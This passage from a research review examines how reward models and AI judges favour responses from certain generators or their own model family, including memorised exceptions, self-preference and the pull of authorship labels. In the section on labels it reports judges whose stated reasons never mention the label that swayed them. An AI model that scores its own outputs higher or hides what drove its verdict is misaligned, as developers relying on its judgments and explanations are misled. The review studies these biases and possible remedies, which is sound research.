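Li and colleagues write that a predictor using only generator identity beats most leading reward models, and their results mostly support this. It outscores them in 23 of 27 comparisons (nine models on three benchmarks). On GenAI-Bench, both UnifiedReward models beat it by more than six points and PickScore ties with it. On VideoGen-RewardBench, one model beats it by a tenth of a point. On VBench-2.0, it beats every reward model by more than ten points.

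A model that beats the source-only predictor by six points must be using something besides the generators' records. It might be judging the quality of each video, or it might be combining an accurate estimate of which generator is stronger with a few other cues. The rest of the study suggests that GenAI-Bench mostly measures the ability to tell strong generators from weak ones. Li and colleagues generated videos from the same prompts with a strong generator and a smaller one, and measured how often each of the nine reward models preferred the strong generator's video. The models ranked in the same order on this task as on GenAI-Bench.

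The reward models' scores on GenAI-Bench had little relation to whether they could notice a specific defect. In another test, the researchers cut a video into six segments and reordered them, which changed the sequence of events but not the individual frames. People chose the original in all 45 pairs they rated. The best reward model, VideoReward, chose it 60.8% of the time, and six of the nine models were at or below chance. Scores on this test had almost no correlation with GenAI-Bench scores (−0.15).

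### VideoReward and generators it had not seen

The benchmark figures describe the labels, so they don't show what any particular reward model has learned. Li and colleagues examined VideoReward, which was trained on human preferences between videos from a fixed set of generators. VBench-2.0 includes two generators outside that set. If the model had learned a ranking of generators, it should treat familiar and unfamiliar ones differently.

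| Generator | In VideoReward's training data | Win rate according to people | Win rate according to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | Yes (other versions) | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| CogVideo | Yes | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Sora | No | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | No | 47.6% | 41.1% |

VideoReward overrated both familiar generators and underrated both unfamiliar ones. The win rate it gave CogVideo, 40.9%, is much closer to CogVideo's win rate in the training data (44.8%) than to the one people gave it on the new videos. People liked Sora almost as much as Kling, but under VideoReward's scores Sora lost more comparisons than it won.

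Four generators are very few, and Li and colleagues note that this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Kling is also an uncertain case, since the benchmark used a version that was not in the training data. Guessing does not explain the pattern well. VideoReward was close to guessing on this benchmark, which would pull every win rate towards 50%. That would account for the errors on Sora and CogVideo, but the win rates for Kling and HunyuanVideo moved away from 50%. The result is suggestive, but confirming it would take a test with many more unseen generators.

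### Memorised exceptions in PRISM

For text, the most detailed evidence comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, who asked what reward models memorise. They used counterfactual memorization, a measure that compares a model's behaviour on an example when the example was in its training data and when it was not. For a preference pair, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the response the person preferred. Then

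$$\text{memorization} = \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair in training data}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p \mid \text{pair held out}\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many training runs. Suppose a reward model gives the right response a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.85 without having seen it. The difference is only 0.05, because the model could work out the answer from what it had learned elsewhere. If the figures are 0.9 and 0.3, the difference is 0.6, and the model got the pair right only by memorising it.

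To estimate these averages, the researchers trained the same small reward model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out from the other five. They divided the data by user, so each subset contained either all of a person's choices or none of them.

To look for properties of the pairs that explained the results, they then measured 84 features of each response, including length, politeness, emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They added what PRISM and Community Alignment record about users and generators. They used a second model to predict each pair's memorization from these features, and Shapley values, a standard method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

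In PRISM, generator identity contributed most to the predicted memorization, with an average contribution of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the user preferred the winner and 0.20 for length and complexity. It also contributed most to performance on held-out pairs (0.44, followed by length and complexity at 0.36) and on training pairs.

The direction of the effect resembles the worked example with generators A and B. The reward models strongly favoured some of the 21 generators, and their ranking of the generators was close to the users' ranking (Kendall's tau between 0.81 and 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). When a favoured generator's response lost, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. They had learned to prefer certain generators as a general rule and memorised the exceptions.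 Performance also dropped on same-source pairs, where the rule is no help, especially on those in the training set.

The study does not show that the reward models ignored quality. None of the measured features compares how correct two responses are, so if some generators are correct more often, the analysis would attribute that difference to generator identity. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations because they did not experimentally alter the responses. They held out each pair only five times, so the estimates are noisy. A smaller replication on PRISM with a 3B model led to the same conclusions, but reward models in current use are often much larger.

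### A recruitment artefact with one generator

All responses in Community Alignment came from the same model, so the reward models could not use generator identity. They apparently learned something about how the dataset's creators had recruited annotators. Information about the user contributed more to memorization than anything except how strongly people preferred the winning response. Most of that contribution came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on this group's choices when its members were held out.

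Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other annotators in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. But almost everyone in the group came from a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had added to reach more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of data collection through subtle differences in these people's prompts and choices.

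That conclusion is less secure than the one about generators. Wave and education overlap almost completely, so the data cannot separate their effects. This group's preferences may also simply be hard to predict from other people's. Still, the case resembles the Spanish X-rays. Using a single generator removes one source of confounding but leaves any others in place.

### General-purpose text reward models

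The reward models in PRISM were small and trained on a single dataset. Developers more often use reward models trained on large mixtures of preference data, and researchers have found weaker effects in those models.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five such reward models give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models. They could not simply compare average scores by generator, because better generators should score higher. Instead they measured how typical a response is of a given language model. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and text in its own style tends to receive high probabilities. For language model $m$, prompt $x$ and response $y$, they computed

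$$s_m(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)} \sum_t \log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Dividing by the response's size in bytes makes the values comparable between language models that split text into tokens differently.

Bland, predictable text scores high with every language model, so the researchers subtracted the median over the other models in a panel of ten:

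$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p$$

A positive $\Delta s_m$ means the response is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward for 4,800 responses that 24 language models wrote to real user prompts. If a reward model's scores did not depend on style and style were unrelated to quality, the correlation would be near zero.

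The mean absolute correlation between style and reward across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, so a reward model may favour one style and penalise another. Squaring the correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward on average, and 4% to 16% in the individual cases. The correlations remained significant when the researchers changed the panel, the normalisation or the type of correlation.

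Fein and colleagues describe this as style contaminating the reward, but their measure cannot fully separate style from quality. If text typical of a certain Qwen model also tends to be more helpful, even a perfect reward model would show a positive correlation. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts, so a reward model that gives higher scores to programming answers would appear to favour whichever language model is relatively good at predicting code.

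Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) dealt with quality differently in *RewardBench 2*, where they tested whether a reward model prefers the output of the language model it started from. They had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight generators to each of 977 prompts. Every reward model ranked the same responses, so differences in quality between generators affect all of them equally. The researchers could then compare how high each group of reward models ranked a generator relative to the other groups.

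Each group ranked responses from its own base model or that model's family higher than the other groups did. The difference was statistically significant, but Malik and colleagues call it slight. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on another collection did. The preference for the base model persisted among reward models with the same training data, so the two effects are at least partly separate. A reward model can therefore acquire a leaning from its base model even if its preference data contains none, which is a different route from the one in PRISM. AI judges may have a similar preference for their own writing.

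### Why the effects differ in size

A source-only predictor's 78% accuracy and an average correlation of 0.1 seem to describe two different problems, partly because they measure different things. The 78% comes from a benchmark's labels and shows what a model could gain by learning which generators win, while the correlation shows how trained models actually score text.

A rank correlation can be converted to a percentage that is easier to compare with the EmoPrefer result. If reward and typicality have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.1 means that the response more typical of the language model gets the higher reward in about 53% of randomly chosen pairs. At 0.4, this rises to about 64%. The strongest individual cases in general-purpose reward models are therefore not far from the 66% of EmoPrefer labels that follow the source prior, but the average case is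 much weaker.

Both studies of general-purpose reward models could also miss a large source effect. Fein and colleagues measured resemblance to one language model at a time, and resemblance only roughly indicates authorship. A reward model that favoured a third of all generators and disfavoured another third could show a small correlation with each. Their panel included only open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, because the calculation requires token probabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic do not fully provide. Malik and colleagues compared reward models with each other, so any preference they all share, such as one for text that resembles GPT-4o's, would cancel out.

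The choice of test pairs matters even more. Counter-prior pairs reveal a dependence that an overall score hides. The text-only emotion judge scored 66.5 on all pairs but only 20.4 on the third that were counter-prior. The correlations and rankings for general-purpose reward models cover all responses together, so they are not comparable with the 63% to 80% from the emotion study.

Other differences are probably real. Win rates vary widely between generators in EmoPrefer-V2 (32% to 79%) and in the video benchmarks (17% to 81% in VideoGen-RewardBench). This spread seems to matter more than the number of generators, since generator names alone predict the labels about as well with 12 video generators as with four. General-purpose reward models train on large mixtures of many collections, where a generator's style predicts the label less reliably.

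Finally, a model relies less on source when it can judge the content. A reward model that can recognise a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can penalise it by much more than the 1.39-point lead in the worked example. The emotion judges got no measurable benefit from the video, and most of the video reward models could not detect whether events happened in the right order. Because these models have so little other evidence to use, even a modest source prior can decide most of their comparisons.

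## How AI judges respond to hidden and declared authorship

Unlike most reward models, an AI judge may receive a label naming the author of each response, because its instructions are ordinary text. It might favour an unlabelled response that resembles its own writing, or score the same response differently when the label changes. Researchers measure the effect of style by hiding all names, and the effect of labels by changing the label while keeping the response the same.

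Much of this research goes back to a 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that language models could to some extent tell their own outputs from other text, and that this ability was associated with a preference for their own outputs. A second group used different prompts and found that models simply identified whichever answer they judged best as their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) supports both accounts. Models tended to claim the better text as theirs, but three models trained to recognise their own writing also began to prefer it more often.

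A judge can favour its own style without knowing whose style it is. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance at identifying which of ten models had written a text. Desai and colleagues found that the newest models are much better at this, but the experiments below measure preference, whether or not the judge recognises the writer.

### Separating self-preference from quality

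A judge that prefers its own answers is not biased if those answers are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other seven judges also ranked its answers highly, placing them second on average. Qwen3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of the others, but this was still slightly higher than the other judges ranked it.

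Some researchers avoid the problem by using questions with a known answer. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used multiple-choice questions about long texts and kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 was right in 66% of its pairs but, as a judge, chose its own answer in 73%.

Even a preference for one's own wrong answer may have nothing to do with authorship, because a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging other models' answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions that the judge had got wrong, replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer, and kept the competing answer the same. Their measure is

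$$P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 43%. With the second figure as a baseline, only 19 points are left as possible self-preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two figures were almost equal. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the baseline. This excess was often largest in the bigger models. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% may not apply to current ones.

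Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers compare a judge with other judges. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the judge that wrote it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

If judges give scores instead of ranks, researchers also have to correct for how strict each judge is. In Chinese conversations from *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companionship, GPT-5.1 scored OpenAI's systems only 0.016 points higher than the other judges did. But it scored systems unrelated to any of the judges 0.263 points lower than the others did, so its relative preference for OpenAI's systems was 0.279 points.

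Comparing judges with each other cannot show which is right, because a judge that ranks its own answer higher may be correctly valuing something the others overlook.

### Unsigned answers from the same family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. A judge from each of four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared every pairing of the families' responses to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own responses.

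The obvious measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family than the other families, but this mostly measures quality. Suppose the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ picks family $c$ is

$$P(j,c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the family's strength according to all four judges and $\gamma_{jc}$ is any extra support from this particular judge. For family $f$, comparing families within one judge gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes the family's strength. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which does not.

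| Family | Own family against other families, same judge | Own judge against other judges, same family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +16.0 points | +7.6 points |
| Yi | −0.4 points | +7.6 points |

The Yi judge favored its own responses, picking them 49.7% of the time while the other three judges picked them only 42.1% of the time, a corrected gap of 7.6 points. By the first measure, Yi had appeared fair and Qwen heavily biased. The corrected gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average was 6.7.

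Differences in quality do not seem to explain these figures. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 comparisons, and controlling for that verdict did not reduce the family effect. But the annotators often disagreed on other items, so they may have missed small differences in quality.

Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This is a correlation, and text that is more predictable to a judge could also be better by that judge's standards. The result resembles the finding that reward models lean towards the language model they started from.

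The 6.7-point average may understate the preference, because the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. In 55.4% of cases, the judge changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. Among the consistent verdicts the effect was 21.1 points, but those verdicts come disproportionately from the more stable judges. The overall average also depends on the panel, falling to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

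### Unsigned medical answers

With names hidden, each of the eight judges in the medical study ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average while the others ranked them at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's gap was 0.97, but it could hardly have been much larger because the other judges already placed its answers near the top.

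The judges were instructed not to guess who had written an answer. Their instructions also listed five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and judges might have favoured answers written to suit those criteria. But on 100 questions judged without the criteria, the average gap was 1.26 places. In simulated doctor-patient consultations, the gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded review by physicians, so it is unknown whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own answers or the other judges underrate them.

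In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that eight of 20 models favoured their own responses when judging, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Each model compared pairs of responses that two other AI judges had scored nearly equally. The researchers measured how often the model picked its own response in both presentation orders, then subtracted the baseline of how often it picked a given response when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Because the two scoring judges determined which responses counted as equal, a model that disagreed with them about what makes a good answer could appear biased in either direction.

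Judges also have less room for favouritism when the verdict is simple. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a panel of three judges labelled the behaviour of AI agents as safe or unsafe. Replacing the judge from the same company as the agent's model changed the share of "safe" labels by at most 2.0 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, the other two judges stayed on the panel and could have outvoted a biased one.

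### A task with no writing to recognise

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether. Ten models were given a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 it judged most useful, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote none of the sentences, only the choice of sentences could reveal which model had made a selection. That choice was still a substantial clue, since a simple classifier identified the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

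Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap (4.88 against 3.79), but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06.

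This estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten judges, the same statistical model gives a significant estimate of 0.181 points. The researchers then fitted a model that allowed self-preference to differ between judges, and the average effect was not significant even with all ten. The estimated differences between judges were large, so some may have favoured their own selections while others did the opposite.

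### What labels do

Chae and colleagues then added authorship labels. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one from another model. The judge saw every selection under both labels, one of which was false.

| | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
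|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. A repeat of the experiment used research proposals that another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised their overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered their feasibility rating by 0.12.

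Labels that don't refer to the judge can also affect its verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. All the texts were human-written, but the researchers labelled each as coming from a human, a language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the two labels in each pair and measured how much more often the judge picked the first text.

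| Labels swapped | Change in how often the judge picked the first text |
|---|---|
| Human and language model | 4 to 22 points |
| Human and unknown | 3 to 14 points |
| Language model and unknown | 4 to 5 points |
| Human expert and unknown (GPT-4o, questions only) | 18 points |

Each figure comes from 100 pairs and has no confidence interval, so the smallest ones could be noise. The direction was the same for both judges and both kinds of text. The label "expert" had a larger effect than "human" in the one setting where the researchers tested it.

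The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the label, so developers who read a judge's explanations would not discover that the label had affected it.

People respond to labels too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI judges decided which of two passages better matched a literary style. Swapping the human and AI labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3, both towards the passage labelled as human. Human annotators who can see which generator wrote a response could therefore add their own bias to preference data.

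### Why the results are compatible

The judges favoured their own unsigned medical answers but not their own unsigned story selections, probably because the medical answers gave them more style to react to. A medical answer shows its generator's vocabulary, structure, level of detail and choice of evidence, while a story selection shows only which story elements a model prefers, since every model's selections use sentences from the same list. This also explains how wording could matter so much in the family study and not at all in the story task.

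This explanation comes from comparing studies that also differ in their judges, scales and statistics. Style also doesn't determine the direction of the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often rejected its own responses, so a model can evidently prefer a different style from the one it writes in.

Mahbub and Feng came closer to a direct test by changing the style within a single task. They replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms and looked at the cases where that answer was wrong. Accuracy rose for all nine judges, for example from 26.8% to 33.5% for Mistral Small and from 28.8% to 32.2% for Kimi K2. Human raters saw no difference in quality, and the change had much less effect on judges with no answer of their own in the pair. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that the new words made the answers worse.

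### Hiding names as a remedy

To hide authorship, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, removes the names of models and companies from the text and replaces folder names with codes. It also withholds the cost per token, which would identify the company. Writing style still remains, according to the benchmark's description.

In the story experiment, a label alone moved scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, which suggests that hiding labels is worthwhile. But in the medical study, hiding names did not reduce self-preference. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the average self-preference gap was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown.

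The two experiments used different labels, which may explain why their results differ in direction. Chae and colleagues told the judge outright that a selection was its own. Ansari and colleagues gave the name of the model, and a judge that can't reliably identify its own name and version might not recognize that the name refers to itself. Judges in the medical study also compared eight full answers, so a label was a smaller part of the information they had.

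Disguising the style as well is harder than the synonym result suggests. Mahbub and Feng also had the judge paraphrase the competing answer so that both answers would be in its own style, but self-preference rose. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which in these cases was its own wrong one. Rewriting can't remove that kind of preference without changing what the answer says.

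Changing the judge's task can reduce self-preference somewhat. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked four of the models that favoured themselves to choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and by much less for the others.

A benchmark can also leave out any judge related to a model under test. In *Re-Search* (2026), three judges each rated their own family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did, but leaving out the related judge did not change the ranking of the models. A related judge has more effect on close comparisons. When Awuni and colleagues used a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a panel with judges from all four families.

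## The case that source is evidence of quality

A reward model's dependence on source may be justified. Source-only predictors may score well mainly because annotators notice which generators are better, and in that case a generator's record is evidence of the quality of its next answer.

Standard statistics supports using the source when quality is hard to judge. Suppose the quality of generator $g$'s responses varies around an average $\mu_g$ with variance $\tau^2$, and a reward model's reading of one response, $\hat q$, has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. If both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the response's quality is

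$$w\,\hat q + (1-w)\,\mu_g, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the error in reading a response is as large as the variation between responses, the generator's average gets half the weight in estimating that response's quality. A model that can check an answer exactly should ignore the source. The emotion judges gained nothing measurable from the video, so they had good reason to rely on the source.

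### Labelling pairs by source alone

The best evidence for this position comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which labelling responses by the size of the model that wrote them worked about as well, on average, as having GPT-4o judge them. The researchers paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels when it judged the same pairs. A language model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before this training, 63.4 after training on the size labels, and 62.9 after training on GPT-4o's labels. However, training on GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score on a test of truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7).

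The paper also proves that, for logistic regression, such labels can work even when many are wrong. The difference between a stronger and a weaker teacher points partly towards the right answer and partly in irrelevant directions. With many dimensions, the irrelevant part rarely reinforces the student's own errors, so the student improves if training stops early enough. A consistent difference in style is less favourable because training can reinforce it in every pair.

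Knowing which source is better does not guarantee useful data. When the researchers paired responses from Qwen's 72B model with responses from its 32B or 14B model, training on the pairs made the student worse. They suspect that both responses were so much better than the student's own that training discouraged good behaviour.

Like Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2.5-VL tended to agree with the source prior without having seen any preference labels. Yang and colleagues found that it picked the favoured generator's emotion description in 67% of counter-prior pairs, though it may share the annotators' taste in style. When the researchers removed features correlated with source and length, their text judge fell to near chance. They acknowledge this might also have removed legitimate signs of quality.

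### Three paths from source to label

Source can legitimately affect preference through quality, as when a generator writes a more accurate answer and the annotator prefers it for its accuracy.

A generator opens its answers in a characteristic way, and the reward model learns to reward that opening because it often appeared in winning responses. The model can learn this shortcut even if the opening did not influence any annotator.

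If annotators like a style, it affects their preference directly, and developers have to decide whether to reward it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application. According to *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), a feature can be spurious in two senses, either because it does not cause the label or because its association with the label is unlikely to hold elsewhere. A habitual opening is often spurious in both senses. Generator identity affects the label through quality, but the association may change when a developer releases a new version.

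Confounding in the strict sense requires something that influences both the source and the label. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions, receive technical answers and prefer technical answers. The paper does not discuss generator identity, but a similar problem arises if people choose which generator to use. If people who like generator A's style choose A and then rate its answers, the ratings will partly reflect who gave them, and A will look better than other people would find it.

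Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this kind of confounding matters, using data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The first group's prompts asked for assistance, while the second group's tried to elicit harmful behaviour. When prompt type and rating goal always matched in training, three kinds of reward model were all less than 55% accurate on the opposite combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as they added mismatched examples to the training data.

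### What each remedy should hold fixed

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make three assumptions to predict how people would judge responses they have not seen. The recorded label must be the one the person would give to that prompt and pair of responses (consistency). Pairs must be assigned to people independently of those people's preferences (unconfoundedness). Every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing (positivity).

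No dataset can cover all possible text, so two assumptions about features replace the third assumption. A limited set of features must capture everything in the text that affects preference (latent sufficiency), and every combination of those features must be possible (latent positivity). These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for learning preferences.

Latent positivity is the hardest condition for preference data with a strong source prior to meet. To separate quality from style, a reward model needs good responses in the usual loser's style and bad ones in the usual winner's, with labels that reflect the difference in quality. Dolci Think DPO cannot provide such labels because it marks the larger model's response as preferred in every pair.

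Training on correlated features can make a reward model less accurate, even when both features are legitimate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labelled UltraFeedback pairs by a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They varied the correlation between the two features in training, then tested the reward models on pairs in which it was negative. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs like the training pairs, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would barely have revealed the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback itself is 0.63. Quality and style, if equally correlated, should be at least as hard to separate as these two features.

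Each remedy therefore has to hold something different fixed:

| Remedy | What to hold fixed | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove source information in training | Quality | Style, which should not change the score |
| Balance sources at collection | Each generator's win rate against each opponent | Quality within each pairing |
| Test separately by source | The generator, or the generator pairing | Quality |
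| Prevent confounding by users | The mix of prompts and raters | The generator |

The first row asks for less than complete independence from source. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a variable $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$. If $Z$ is the generator, a reward model that met this condition would have to give A's and B's answers to a prompt the same score, however much they differed in quality. It could not rank generators at all. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant predictor discards everything in the text that $Z$ influences, even information that would be useful in every setting. This is the formal version of the worry that erasing source erases quality.

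A more reasonable goal is for the reward $r$ to be independent of the generator $g$ among responses of equal quality $q$, written $r \perp g \mid q$, rather than independent overall, $r \perp g$. But $q is hard to measure. If annotators' labels already favour one generator's style, holding those labels fixed in place of $q$ preserves that bias.

A penalty that enforces the wrong kind of independence can make a model more sensitive to the feature it is supposed to ignore. This happened in one of Veitch and colleagues' experiments with product reviews, where the penalty did not match the causal structure. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that even a model that satisfies the right independence condition can change its prediction when only the irrelevant feature changes.

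### Models tuned to one hospital

In medicine, the source of an image can indicate how common and how severe a disease is. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five. A patient with that shadow would have a 72% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the prevalence is 34.2%, but only 6% at the NIH, where it is 1.2%. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them.

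Some clinicians and researchers go further and defend models that work at only one hospital. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue that the demand for universal models often produces systems with mediocre or poor performance at many hospitals. In their hypothetical example, a model at hospital A predicts a contagious infection well enough to help staff prevent outbreaks, but it fails at hospital B, which lacks A's policy on antibiotic use. They see no reason for A to abandon the model as long as it keeps working on new patients there and staff update it if the policy changes.

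Futoma and colleagues still want general models for research into the biology of a disease, because that biology should not depend on a hospital's equipment or habits. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, makes a similar exception in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He calls the requirement that models generalize "a bit misplaced" but thinks models based on biology alone should work the same way for everyone.

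Intensive-care data gives this defence some support. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, used records from a Dresden hospital and a US database. The best local models predicted death with an AUC of 0.897 in Dresden and 0.885 on the US data. When models trained on one dataset were applied to the other, their AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.12. Training on Dresden data alone worked better than adding 55,832 US records once the hospital had about 500 records of its own for logistic regression, 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for boosted decision trees.

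Some of the local advantage came from patterns that should not be treated as medical facts. Models trained in Dresden associated higher levels of the blood protein albumin with a higher risk of death, the opposite of what the medical literature reports. Dresden also appears to record room air as 21% oxygen for patients without a ventilator, which helps explain why models from the two places learned opposite relationships between oxygen supply and death. Such patterns can improve predictions in Dresden, but basing treatment on them could harm patients.

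Futoma and colleagues recognise this danger and want hospitals to ask whether a model is right for the right reasons. In one well-known dataset, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than those without asthma because they received more intensive care. A model can correctly predict their survival, but a hospital that gave them less care because of that prediction would put them at risk.

### Where the source prior helps a reward model

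Whether the prior helps depends on how the developer uses the scores. In reinforcement learning, the reward model compares responses from a single language model, the policy, which the developer is training. Every response has the same source, so the source bonus cancels and the prior cannot help.

The shortcut can still distort rewards there, because samples from one policy vary in style and some resemble a favoured generator's writing more than others. A reward model that recognises sources by style may score those samples higher, even though the generator's record is no longer evidence of their quality.

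A model tuned to one hospital always sees patients from the same source, so knowing the hospital doesn't change which patients rank highest. The local prevalence still helps make each patient's predicted probability accurate, and doctors may need that probability as well as the ranking. A reward model's source bonus is also constant when every response comes from the same source, but it has no comparable use.

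When a developer compares different systems, the prior does help, as long as the records are recent and come from similar prompts and raters. But developers often make these comparisons to find out whether a new system is better, and a new system has no record. VideoReward's low scores for Sora may be an example of this problem.

New generators cause problems even for judges that could not have learned to prefer one source over another. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator, so that differences in style between generators could not help them pick the correct one. Some judges trained on answers from older, weaker generators and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct answer in both presentation orders.

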